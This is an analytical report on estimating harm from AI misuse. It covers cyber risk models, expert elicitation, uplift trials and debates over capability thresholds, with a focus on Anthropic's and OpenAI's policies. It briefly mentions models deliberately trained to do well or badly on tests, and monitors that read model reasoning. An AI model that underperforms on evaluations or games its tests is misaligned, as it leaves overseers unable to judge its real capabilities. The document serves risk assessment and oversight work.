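The analyst starts by choosing a scenario narrow enough to estimate, with a particular attacker, target and method. Suppose the attackers are gangs with little technical skill who break into hospital networks and demand a ransom. Without AI, ten gangs each make five attempts a year. They have a 20% chance of getting in, then a 40% chance of spreading through the network, then a 50% chance of staying hidden long enough to lock the hospital's files. Multiplying these gives each attempt a 4% chance of success.

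Next, the analyst adjusts these figures for the model, which succeeded in 45% of its runs on the mail-server task. That score doesn't directly give a gang's chance of getting into a real hospital, because the hospital may have repaired the flaw and the gang may use the model badly. So the analyst asks security experts to estimate a gang's chances with help from a model that scores 45%. Suppose they answer 30% for getting in, 50% for spreading and still 50% for staying hidden, which gives a 7.5% chance of doing all three. Suppose they also expect six more gangs to join in.

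All these figures are uncertain, so the experts give a range for each input that they are 90% sure contains the true value.

| Input | Without the model | With the model | 90% range with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 50 | 80 | 20 to 320 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 4% | 7.5% | 2.5% to 22.5% |
| Average cost of a success | $2 million | $2 million | $0.2 million to $20 million |
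| Annual harm, multiplying the best guesses | $4 million | $12 million | |

A Monte Carlo simulation turns the ranges for the three inputs into a range for the result. A computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies the three values, records the answer and repeats this many thousands of times. Here each input is drawn independently from a lognormal distribution, in which double the best guess is as likely as half of it.

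The median result is $12 million a year, the same as before, but the mean is $57 million. Ninety percent of the results lie between $0.7 million and $219 million. The mean is much higher than the median because harm can't fall below zero but can rise far above the median, and the costliest tenth of the simulations contribute about 69% of the mean. The most likely value is only about $0.5 million, so reporting that value alone would understate expected harm by a factor of about 100.

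Better capability tests would leave most of the uncertainty in the harm estimate, because it comes from the cost of an attack, which no test of the model measures. If a perfect test showed that the chance of success was exactly 7.5%, the 90% range would still run from $0.8 million to $176 million.

### Five hacking puzzles and a divided panel

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tested the step that links a test score to an attacker's chance of success. They considered a criminal group that has already tricked its way into a large company and now has to create and deploy working malware. Professional forecasters had put its chance of success at 25% without AI. The researchers showed security experts five puzzles of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. For each one, they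 asked what the group's chance would be if that were the hardest puzzle its AI model could solve.

The researchers invited 20 experts. Seven answered throughout, but the researchers excluded two of them for misreading the question. The experts discussed each puzzle in two separate groups and then revised their estimates. The table gives the average revised estimate for the five experts with a published figure for every puzzle, three in Group A and two in Group B.

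| Time the fastest human team needed | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

For the hardest puzzle, the five estimates average 58%, but nobody on the panel gave a figure between 38% and 70%, so the average doesn't represent any panelist's view.

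Both groups had the same information about the puzzles. Group A thought many gangs are technically weak, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought solving puzzles shows little, because puzzles are tidy and isolated while real malware development is messy. Running the puzzles more often would not settle this disagreement. Murray and colleagues conclude that the field needs tests closer to real operations, such as uplift studies, more than additional puzzles.

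Discussion also made the experts' estimates more similar. One member of Group A, for example, moved from 40% to 55% on the fourth puzzle afterward. The panel therefore gave something closer to two independent opinions than five. Experts also asked whether "can solve" meant once or reliably, and some answered with different assumptions.

### Nine models of cyber misuse

The pilot covered one step of one attack. SaferAI, the nonprofit that ran it, then built complete risk models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes how each risk model combines the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of completing every step, and the damage. The figures for attacks without AI come from incident data and case studies, which a security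 expert checked. The figures for attacks with AI depend on the hardest tasks an AI model can solve on Cybench and on BountyBench, a set of real software flaws.

Human experts supplied the AI figures for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The team approached 43 people and nine agreed. Each had to make 50 estimates, covering ten inputs at five levels of ability, with ranges and reasons, and then repeat the exercise after a discussion. For the other eight scenarios the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different security experts, and had one human expert look for implausible values.

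The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about the chance of completing a step, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Chances can't exceed 100%, which may explain part of the difference. One expert's figure with AI was a third of their figure without it. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI capability.

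The width of an expert's range was also not a reliable sign of how much to trust the estimate. Experts did not consistently give wider ranges when their estimates were further from the rest of the panel's. The correlation between width and distance averaged 0.38, and varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

On average, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans', but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In the ransomware scenario, the human estimates implied a much larger increase in total harm than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

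Murray and colleagues also deal directly with modal summaries. Experts asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, and the team warns that combining such values across experts and inputs is statistically unsound. It uses the best guess and the range to fit a whole curve instead. For quantities, the curve's mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If a hospital attack would most likely cost $2 million, and the cost had to lie between $0.2 million and $20 million, the mean would be $4.7 million, more than twice the most likely value. The simulation takes all its inputs from one expert at a time, so a pessimistic expert's high estimates are used together. With the human estimates for ransomware, the mean harm was above the 75th percentile of the simulated results.

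In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased expected harm. No single input drove the results across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder such skilled attackers, but part of the fall seems to come from the method. The experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the skewed ranges in the no-AI estimates, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the best guess doesn't change.

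The team advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers, which are also out of date. Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench, but by July 2026 the best models solved about 93%, so the benchmark can no longer track progress.

### A dollar figure for public access

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a successor study, applies the same approach to a company's release decisions. It starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides that amount among ten kinds of attack and estimates how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add to each if anyone could use it through a public interface. The estimated total increase is $67.9 billion a year. To reduce that to $1 billion, a company would have to cut dangerous use to about 1.5% of what public access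 allows.

Most of the inputs are the researchers' judgements, and they used single values without running a simulation. About 73% of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware. The researchers think defenders' AI is most mature against these attacks, yet the model includes no benefit to defenders from AI. If defensive AI offset half of that 73%, the total would drop to $43.1 billion.

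The $67.9 billion figure is therefore a poor forecast, but it still supports the weaker conclusion that public access adds more than $1 billion a year. The total scales with the starting estimate, so it would be about $14 billion at the low end of the range and $136 billion at the high end. Reversing the conclusion would take a much larger error elsewhere. The finding about restricted access is easier to reverse because it depends on how often customers evade identity checks and get around monitoring, for which the researchers had no measurements.

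The paper gives no numerical estimate of harm for biology. Analysts can check estimates for cyberattacks against breach reports and adjust them, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is nothing to check against. Anthropic's uplift trials come closest to testing the whole process, from planning to release, but they are not standardized and outsiders cannot replicate them. The paper uses these gaps to identify what to measure next, especially how much AI helps with the physical stages.

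### Do the scores predict real help?

Each of these models needs a multiplier that converts a test score into a change in someone's chance of success. Uplift trials measure that change directly, so they are the best available check on the multiplier.

In biology, test scores have done badly on this check. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties in early 2025. That summer, the nonprofit Active Site ran the laboratory trial with 153 novices that CSIS cites. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants had eight weeks to work through tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials and had no guidance. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading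 models with their safety filters off.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, that interval implies a success rate with AI of between just under 2% and about 17%, so the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. For a more precise answer, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing the results.

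AI had a much larger effect on computer tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The low end of this interval is almost exactly the high end of the laboratory interval. The studies don't contradict each other, because they measured different things. But an analyst who used 4.16 instead of 1.42 in a model of laboratory work would nearly triple the estimated harm.

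*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study that falls between the two. Amazon had 527 people with limited training write attack plans under controlled conditions, with or without an unreleased model. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which ones had AI help. Uplift counted as material only if the improvement was statistically significant, equalled at least 10% of the rating scale, and appeared both in new plans and in revisions of old ones.

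| Kind of weapon | AI-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological results are almost the same in the middle column but differ in the last. The quality of a model's instructions was therefore a poor guide to whether it improved people's plans beyond what a search engine allowed. Results for all four kinds of weapon exceeded the study's 10% threshold for expert-level instruction, so all four would have counted as passes on that measure. The main results give significance tests without intervals, so a "no" doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The experts' ratings are also predictions, since nobody carried out the plans. Amazon added safeguards and reports that the model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds when retested.

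Other published uplift figures need the same care. In Anthropic's trials, people wrote protocols with or without a model. The uplift ratios were 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, against a threshold of 2. Anterola and colleagues point out that these figures came from small samples and were reported without uncertainty intervals. The increase between the two models could be noise, and so could the 0.03 gap between Opus 4.5 and the threshold.

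The newest cyberattack trial is closer to real work than a set of puzzles is. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes 40 participants who each spent eight hours trying to break into an identical test network, half of them with an AI coding agent. Working alone, the agent never gained a foothold on any internal machine. An evaluation of the agent alone would have recorded a fail, but a fail doesn't measure how much the agent helps a person who can get past the point where it stops. With 20 people in each group, a trial like this can detect only large effects. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between groups would be about 31 percentage points, or somewhat less if the matched participants performed similarly.

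Trials also take so long that newer models are released before the results are ready. Participants in Active Site's trial asked chatbots for advice, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that now carry out some biological design work themselves. This could remove steps where novices got stuck in 2025, though physical laboratory work may change more slowly. For now, an analyst should use wide ranges for the multiplier, drawn from trials that resemble the scenario, and should not assume that a better test score brings a proportional increase in real success.

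### False precision and convenient choices

Readers may mistake a figure such as $67.9 billion for a measurement. Estimates from panels of experts carry the same risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected estimates from 272 experts and cautions that the results "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Asking more experts makes the average belief more precise, but the experts may all be wrong in the same direction.

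The inputs can also seem more reliable than they are. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that safety benchmarks typically report a single number without an interval, and that their severity scales lack a principled basis. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same system can look safe or dangerous depending on whether "probability" means the chance of harm in one interaction or at any time in a year, since small chances add up over many uses.

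Such choices let a company arrive at the answer it wants. In the hospital example, narrowing the range for the cost of an attack to $0.5–8 million cuts the mean from $57 million to $31 million. Widening it to $0.08–50 million raises the mean to $145 million. The best guess is $2 million every time, and no outsider could prove any of the three ranges wrong. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that a company that must keep its estimated risk below a limit has reason to produce low estimates, and that the calculation gives them "an added veneer of plausibility".

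These are serious problems, but pass marks share most of them. A company that decides to release a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Take the mail-server task from earlier, with 20 attempts a year and $2 million of harm per success. A developer that sets the pass mark at 50%, and keeps its ordinary safeguards for models that score below it, accepts up to $20 million of expected harm a year from this task. If the true number of attempts is 2,000, it accepts up to $2 billion. A pass mark implies an estimate of attempts and severity, and leaving that estimate unstated only makes it harder to criticise.

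Developers can choose convenient pass marks too. OpenAI and Anthropic use different ones for the same virology test. With a risk model, a critic can at least point to the input that seems wrong, as the two groups in the pilot did. Murray and colleagues give this as their main reason for publishing numbers they don't fully trust.

Developers can also limit manipulation, Koessler and colleagues suggest, by involving external assessors and giving different people different steps to estimate, so that nobody can steer the total. They could also favour experts with a track record on questions with known answers. Parry, Williams and colleagues collected such forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asking 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results of the Active Site trial.

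None of this replaces missing data on catastrophes. A forecaster can be right about how novices perform in a laboratory and wrong about the chance of a pandemic, and nobody can score the pandemic forecast. In cybersecurity, the case for publishing estimates is already strong because common attacks leave a record. For biological weapons, a single figure would mostly depend on which experts were asked, so a developer would do better to publish a separate estimate for each stage and state which estimates have no evidence behind them.

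### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit a company could set. A capability threshold, like the companies' capability levels, is defined by what a model can do. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

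A risk threshold is more principled than a capability threshold because it concerns what people care about. It can also apply the same unit to different dangers, so that a company doesn't accept far more expected harm from cyberattacks than from pathogens just because separate teams set the thresholds. But using one requires estimating risk, and risk estimates are much more uncertain than test results. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

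In the hospital example, suppose society will accept no more than $25 million a year in added expected harm. If the figures without the model are off by the same factor as those with it, a third of the simulated harm would have happened anyway. The model then adds $38 million on average, which is over the limit. Someone who multiplied the best guesses would have found only $8 million and approved the release. A company that adopts a risk threshold has to state whether it applies to the mean, the median or the chance of an extreme loss.

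The developer can then work backwards from harm to a test score. With 80 attempts a year, the added harm reaches $25 million when each attempt has about a 5.8% chance of success. The experts would estimate which test score corresponds to that chance, and the developer would set its capability threshold there, or lower to leave a margin. The result would still be a yes or no, but the threshold would have a stated reason that others could revise when new data on attacks came in.

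Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform these decisions without determining them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but it could still conclude that the estimate was unreliable. They would give risk thresholds a larger role as estimates improve.

That advice dates from 2024, and the estimates have not improved enough since then to change it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still calls risk modelling for frontier AI "nascent" compared with the mature practice of other safety-critical industries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, cites earlier work that attributes the problem to benchmarks, safety arguments and partial risk models developing separately.

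Anterola and colleagues likewise calculate dollar figures, then propose a trigger that doesn't depend on them. A company would strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of completing The Last Ones, the 32-step attack in AISI's tests, is distinguishable from zero within a fixed token budget. They define this as a lower confidence bound above zero, but with the exact method they chose, a single success in any number of runs meets this definition. Kimi K3, which completed the attack in one of ten runs, would have set off the trigger.

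## When is a pass mark the right way to decide?

If a single completed attack is enough to trigger stronger safeguards, a model that finishes once in ten runs gets the same safeguards as one that finishes every time. This rule ignores most of the results, but it can still be sensible because the developer has to make a yes-or-no decision about using the stronger safeguards at launch.

Fixing the mark in advance also helps keep a company from explaining away results it doesn't like. By the time the results arrive, it has spent months on the model and may have announced a launch date. Suppose there are five defensible tests of the same ability, and a dangerous model would fail each one 20% of the time, independently of the others. If the company has to choose its test beforehand, a dangerous model avoids the safeguards 20% of the time. If the company can choose afterwards, the model will have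 failed at least one test 67% of the time, and somebody can argue that this test was the most realistic.

Anthropic says its early thresholds pushed it to develop increasingly accurate filters for dangerous content, because it had made stronger safeguards a condition of launching models that might help people make biological weapons. The filters were part of the safeguards it activated in May 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have built them anyway.

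A pass mark is also easy for outsiders to check. Anyone can see that nine successes fall short of a mark of ten, but testing a claim that overall risk is low takes far more evidence. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024, found stronger agreement with the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds than with any of the other 97 statements. The average was 1.56 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

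### Setting the mark from the cost of being wrong

Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent a harm of 100. If the chance of that harm without them is p, leaving them off costs 100p on average, so they are worth adding once p exceeds 1%. In general, the cutoff is

cost of the safeguards / harm they would prevent

A company that waits to add safeguards until the harm is more likely than not is acting as if the safeguards were half as bad as the harm.

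The 1% is a probability of harm, so the company still has to work out which test score corresponds to it. Suppose it runs a task like the mail-server attack 20 times. Suppose also that dangerous models succeed in 60% of runs and harmless ones in 20%, and that a dangerous model without safeguards is certain to cause the harm. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. Each success multiplies the odds by 3 (60% divided by 20%), and each failure halves them (40% divided by 80%). After seven successes and 13 failures, the chance that the model is dangerous is 2.9%. After six successes and 14 failures, it is 0.5%. With a cutoff of 1%, the company should therefore set the mark at seven successes out of 20.

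The table repeats the calculation for other levels of harm. The last two columns show how often each mark would lead to a mistake.

| Harm prevented, if safeguards cost 1 | Cutoff for the chance of danger | Mark, out of 20 runs | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 9 | 5.7% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1% | 7 | 0.6% | 8.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 4 | 0.005% | 59% |

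As the harm grows, the mark falls and the company has to accept more false alarms. The model that broke into the mail server in nine of 20 runs fell short of a 50% mark, but it would get stronger safeguards under every mark in the table.

The company needs only a rough estimate of the harm. Raising the estimate a hundredfold, from 10 to 1,000, lowers the mark by only two successes, from eight to six. The starting probability doesn't need to be exact either. If the harm is 100, lowering the starting probability from 10% to 1% raises the mark from seven successes to eight.

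People can agree on a mark without settling the argument about harm only because the test separates dangerous models from harmless ones so well. Suppose the test were weaker, and dangerous models succeeded in 40% of runs and harmless ones in 30%. Someone who puts the harm at 10 would set the mark at seven, while someone who puts it at 1,000 would want safeguards even if the model failed all 20 runs.

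### When one score can stand in for risk

A single score can stand in for risk only if a higher score means more risk, whichever model gets it. This is roughly true when the number of attackers, the damage from a successful attack and the strength of the defences are similar for each model. But if a company lets anyone download a weaker model and keeps a stronger one behind identity checks, the weaker model could do more harm despite its lower score.

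The tested skill also has to be one that attackers need. Otherwise, a low score may mean only that they would use another route.

The test must also be hard enough. By February 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of the Cybench hacking puzzles given 30 attempts at each, and that the company's cyber tests could no longer track progress. When a test is too easy, a pass mark can't separate a model that is just capable enough to be dangerous from one that is far more capable.

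Finally, the score has to reflect the model's full ability, and the developer must not train the model to do well or badly on the test. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed (1.20) that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

Narrow hacking tasks come closest to meeting these conditions. A computer can check whether an exploit works, and evaluators can repeat the test many times. Tests of whether a model could help design a new biological weapon fall much further short of them, because nobody can check the end result and the link from score to harm rests mostly on expert opinion.

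### Raising the alarm and giving the all-clear

A company can use a pass mark to trigger caution or to declare a model safe, but a test that is good for one purpose may be poor for the other. Suppose again that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. On a very hard test, dangerous models pass 30% of the time and harmless ones 1% of the time. A pass raises the chance of danger to 77%, which is a clear reason for caution. A fail lowers it only to 7%, so a company with a 1% cutoff should add safeguards whatever the result.

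An easy test, by contrast, is better for ruling out danger. If dangerous models pass it 99.5% of the time and harmless ones 60% of the time, a fail lowers the chance of danger to 0.14%, and the company can reasonably do without the safeguards. A pass raises it only to 16%. Anthropic used to call this use of an easy test "rule-out" and the corresponding use of a hard test "rule-in".

If a model passes the easy test and fails the hard one, the company can neither conclude that the model is dangerous nor rule it out. OpenAI was in this position with Astra when it announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. It paused some internal work, strengthened the encryption of the model's files, and set up monitors that read the model's reasoning and could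 trigger a security response to interrupt risky activity. It had taken a similar approach in June 2025, when it expanded its biology safeguards as its models approached the High level.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that finding before acting, its staff would have kept using a Critical model under weaker controls for several more weeks.

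Whether a single alarm turns out to be correct doesn't show whether "cannot rule out" is a good standard. If a company acts whenever the chance of danger reaches 10%, as many as nine in ten of its alarms could be false. The policy would still be worthwhile if the harm prevented were more than ten times the cost of the precautions. A company that treats each false alarm as an embarrassment will probably start to wait too long to act.

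The standard has two weaknesses. OpenAI gave no probability, so readers can't tell whether "cannot rule out" meant a 2% chance or a 60% chance. And as models outgrow the available tests, evaluators can rule out less and less, so every later model may trigger the standard. Anthropic describes biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act.

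Companies can partly solve this by using a different cutoff for each precaution. Suppose monitoring costs 1 and would prevent half of a harm of 100. It is worth adding once the chance of the harm reaches 2%. Cancelling the release would prevent the other half but cost 20, so it is worthwhile only above 40%. If the chance is 10%, the company should release the model with monitoring. A company that cannot rule out a harm can therefore reasonably take cheap precautions, but it needs stronger evidence to justify expensive ones.

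### Why Anthropic moved towards overall judgement

Anthropic's policy once relied much more on fixed pass marks. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

The company had already begun to tie its capability thresholds less closely to particular tests. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in October 2024 it stopped naming its tests in advance and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also dropped a fixed safety buffer because the science of evaluation could not justify a precise figure.

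The Opus 4.6 system card of February 2026 describes how Anthropic decided whether the model had crossed one of its capability thresholds, the ability to do everything a junior researcher does when working remotely for the company. Anthropic could easily have ruled this out if the model had scored below certain marks, but it had roughly reached them. Anthropic still ruled it out, relying mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the whole job with current or near-future tools.

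Even if those 16 were a random sample of well-informed staff, up to 17% of such staff could have disagreed. Some of the 16 also thought the model would qualify with powerful enough tools, and an experimental set of tools more than doubled its performance on one test. The evidence was therefore much weaker than a low score on a good rule-out test would have been.

But Anthropic also made it less important whether Opus 4.6 crossed the threshold. Crossing it would have required a certain level of security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risk from models pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic had promised to write reports to that standard for its new frontier models whether or not they crossed the threshold, and did so for Opus 4.6. When a developer can readily add the safeguards, doing so often takes less work than arguing about whether a model needs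 them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. In its announcement, Anthropic said that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected and that the science of evaluation could not settle the doubtful cases. It also thought that the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It could have made those safeguards easy to satisfy by defining them differently, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

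Anthropic's other main argument was that the world could end up less safe if it paused while less careful companies continued. A pause that other companies ignore has large downsides and may prevent little harm. If the downsides outweigh the harm it would prevent, there is no cutoff, because no probability of danger would justify the pause. The logic is sound, but it depends on a prediction about competitors that can't be checked by testing a model, and the conclusion is convenient for the company making the prediction.

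Only the ambiguity of the thresholds is an argument against pass marks themselves. The cost of safeguards and the behaviour of competitors are reasons to reconsider what a company should do after a model reaches a mark, and they would be just as troublesome if Anthropic could measure risk perfectly.

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview was the first under the new policy. Anthropic said it would put less emphasis on "rule-in" and "rule-out" tests and more on its overall assessment of risk, though it still had to say whether it thought the model had crossed each threshold. Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of the most objective tests. The remaining evidence included performance trends, which Anthropic called noisy and backward-looking, and reports from internal users, which it called inherently subjective.

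The same card gives an example of a threshold worded more broadly than Anthropic intended. The threshold for novel biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" certain groups make them. Anthropic accepted that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met it, because they made such groups more productive in general. Anthropic instead judged Mythos Preview by the danger it had meant the threshold to describe, found that the model had not crossed the threshold, and changed the definition in May.

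Anthropic also used overall judgement to address a danger that its policy's thresholds did not cover. It did not make Mythos Preview generally available, mainly because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic states that the policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks, did not require this decision. A company that restricted models only when they crossed a listed threshold would have had no reason to withhold this one.

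### What the current policy requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and was still current when the company last updated its policy page on 2 December. It keeps the capability thresholds but sets no test scores for them. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that discusses whether its models have crossed the thresholds, how much risk remains after safeguards, and whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, must also approve the report.

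The threshold for automated AI research comes closest to a numerical mark. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly accounting for much of the increase. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain.

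A July revision made clear that a large contribution from AI is not enough by itself to meet the threshold. If AI tools kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed to half its former pace, the threshold would not be met, even though progress would be twice as fast as without AI. Anthropic says it wants to detect progress that keeps accelerating, but concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

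The events of November show how much room for interpretation this leaves. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, the company told investors that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected progress. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

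The difference could affect whether Anthropic must get an external review. It must get one when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses this threshold and the public version leaves out information needed to judge the risk. It is unclear whether a finding about the company's overall progress counts as a model crossing the threshold. Anthropic's own executives, its board or the Trust decide whether the omissions are serious enough to require a review.

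### Harder to check and easier to bend

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, researchers at GovAI, were at first mostly negative about version 3.0. They worried most about Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause. A pause would show the world that a company takes a danger seriously, and they doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would get the same reaction as a pause if the company released the model anyway. They also object that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

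They came to view the new policy more favorably as they studied it. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. They had also doubted that the company would pause, since the old policy let it relax its safeguards if competitors were not matching them. They concluded that it is better to be honest about such limits than to retain a promise the company won't keep, and that Risk Reports partly make up for losing that promise.

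Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the old text had warned that it might. This is true, and it weakens the claim that a written threshold binds a company. But Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of each new version, so anyone can see that it redefined the biological threshold in May and the research threshold in July. If its experts gave less weight to a worrying result, no marked-up copy would show it.

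In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the critic Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic, in its August 2026 Risk Report, several times concedes what amount to his objections and then reaches the same conclusions as before. A company that uses a pass mark can also stick to its conclusion despite the evidence, but readers would see that the decision didn't match the test result.

Outsiders can still check an overall judgement if they have enough access. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR reviewed the report using non-public material, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR then published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines it described (METR, 2026).

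In its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two findings are consistent, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. If METR's suspicion is right, Anthropic recognised the warning almost four months late.

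The expert survey helps explain why neither approach satisfies everyone. Schuett and colleagues found strong agreement (1.23) that companies should add safeguards when a model exceeds a capability threshold, but almost equally strong agreement (1.21) that the limits of existing tests make such thresholds hard to set and evaluate. Respondents also thought that conflicts of interest could influence the process (1.54), and they firmly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43). The average response was exactly zero on whether a company should be strictly barred from releasing a model that exceeds a limit on estimated risk.

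These results favour marks that trigger action and that outsiders can verify, but they don't settle whether marks are better than overall judgement. The survey didn't include a question about whether thresholds were the right tool, and the researchers acknowledge that its questions may have implied that they were. It also took place more than a year before Anthropic changed its policy.

### A fixed trigger with the full results

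A company could fix a pass mark in advance and also publish the full results. Suppose the mark is seven successes out of 20, and a new model succeeds five times. The model falls short, so the company launches it with ordinary safeguards, but publishes the five successes, how far the other 15 runs got, and the scores of earlier versions. A critic who thinks the harm would be 10,000 times the cost of safeguards can see that the model has passed the critic's own mark of four. Both sides then know that they disagree about the harm, not about the model. If the previous versions succeeded once and three times, everyone can also see that the next one may reach seven.

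Publishing more evidence gives the company more ways to explain away a result it dislikes. If the model succeeds eight times, someone may point out that most of the successes came from one unusual trick. A one-way rule would prevent this by letting the company use judgement to add safeguards that the mark did not require, as happened with Mythos Preview, but not to remove safeguards that the mark had triggered. In the example, about 9% of harmless models would get unnecessary safeguards, which is a small loss when the burden of safeguards is set at 1 and the harm at 100.

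For very expensive measures, a one-way rule would bring back the incentive GovAI described. A company that would have to pause for months after a bad result has a reason to choose a gentler test or delay testing. The rule could let an independent reviewer with full access lift the pause, so that a false alarm would not lead to a months-long pause and the company could not end the pause on its own.

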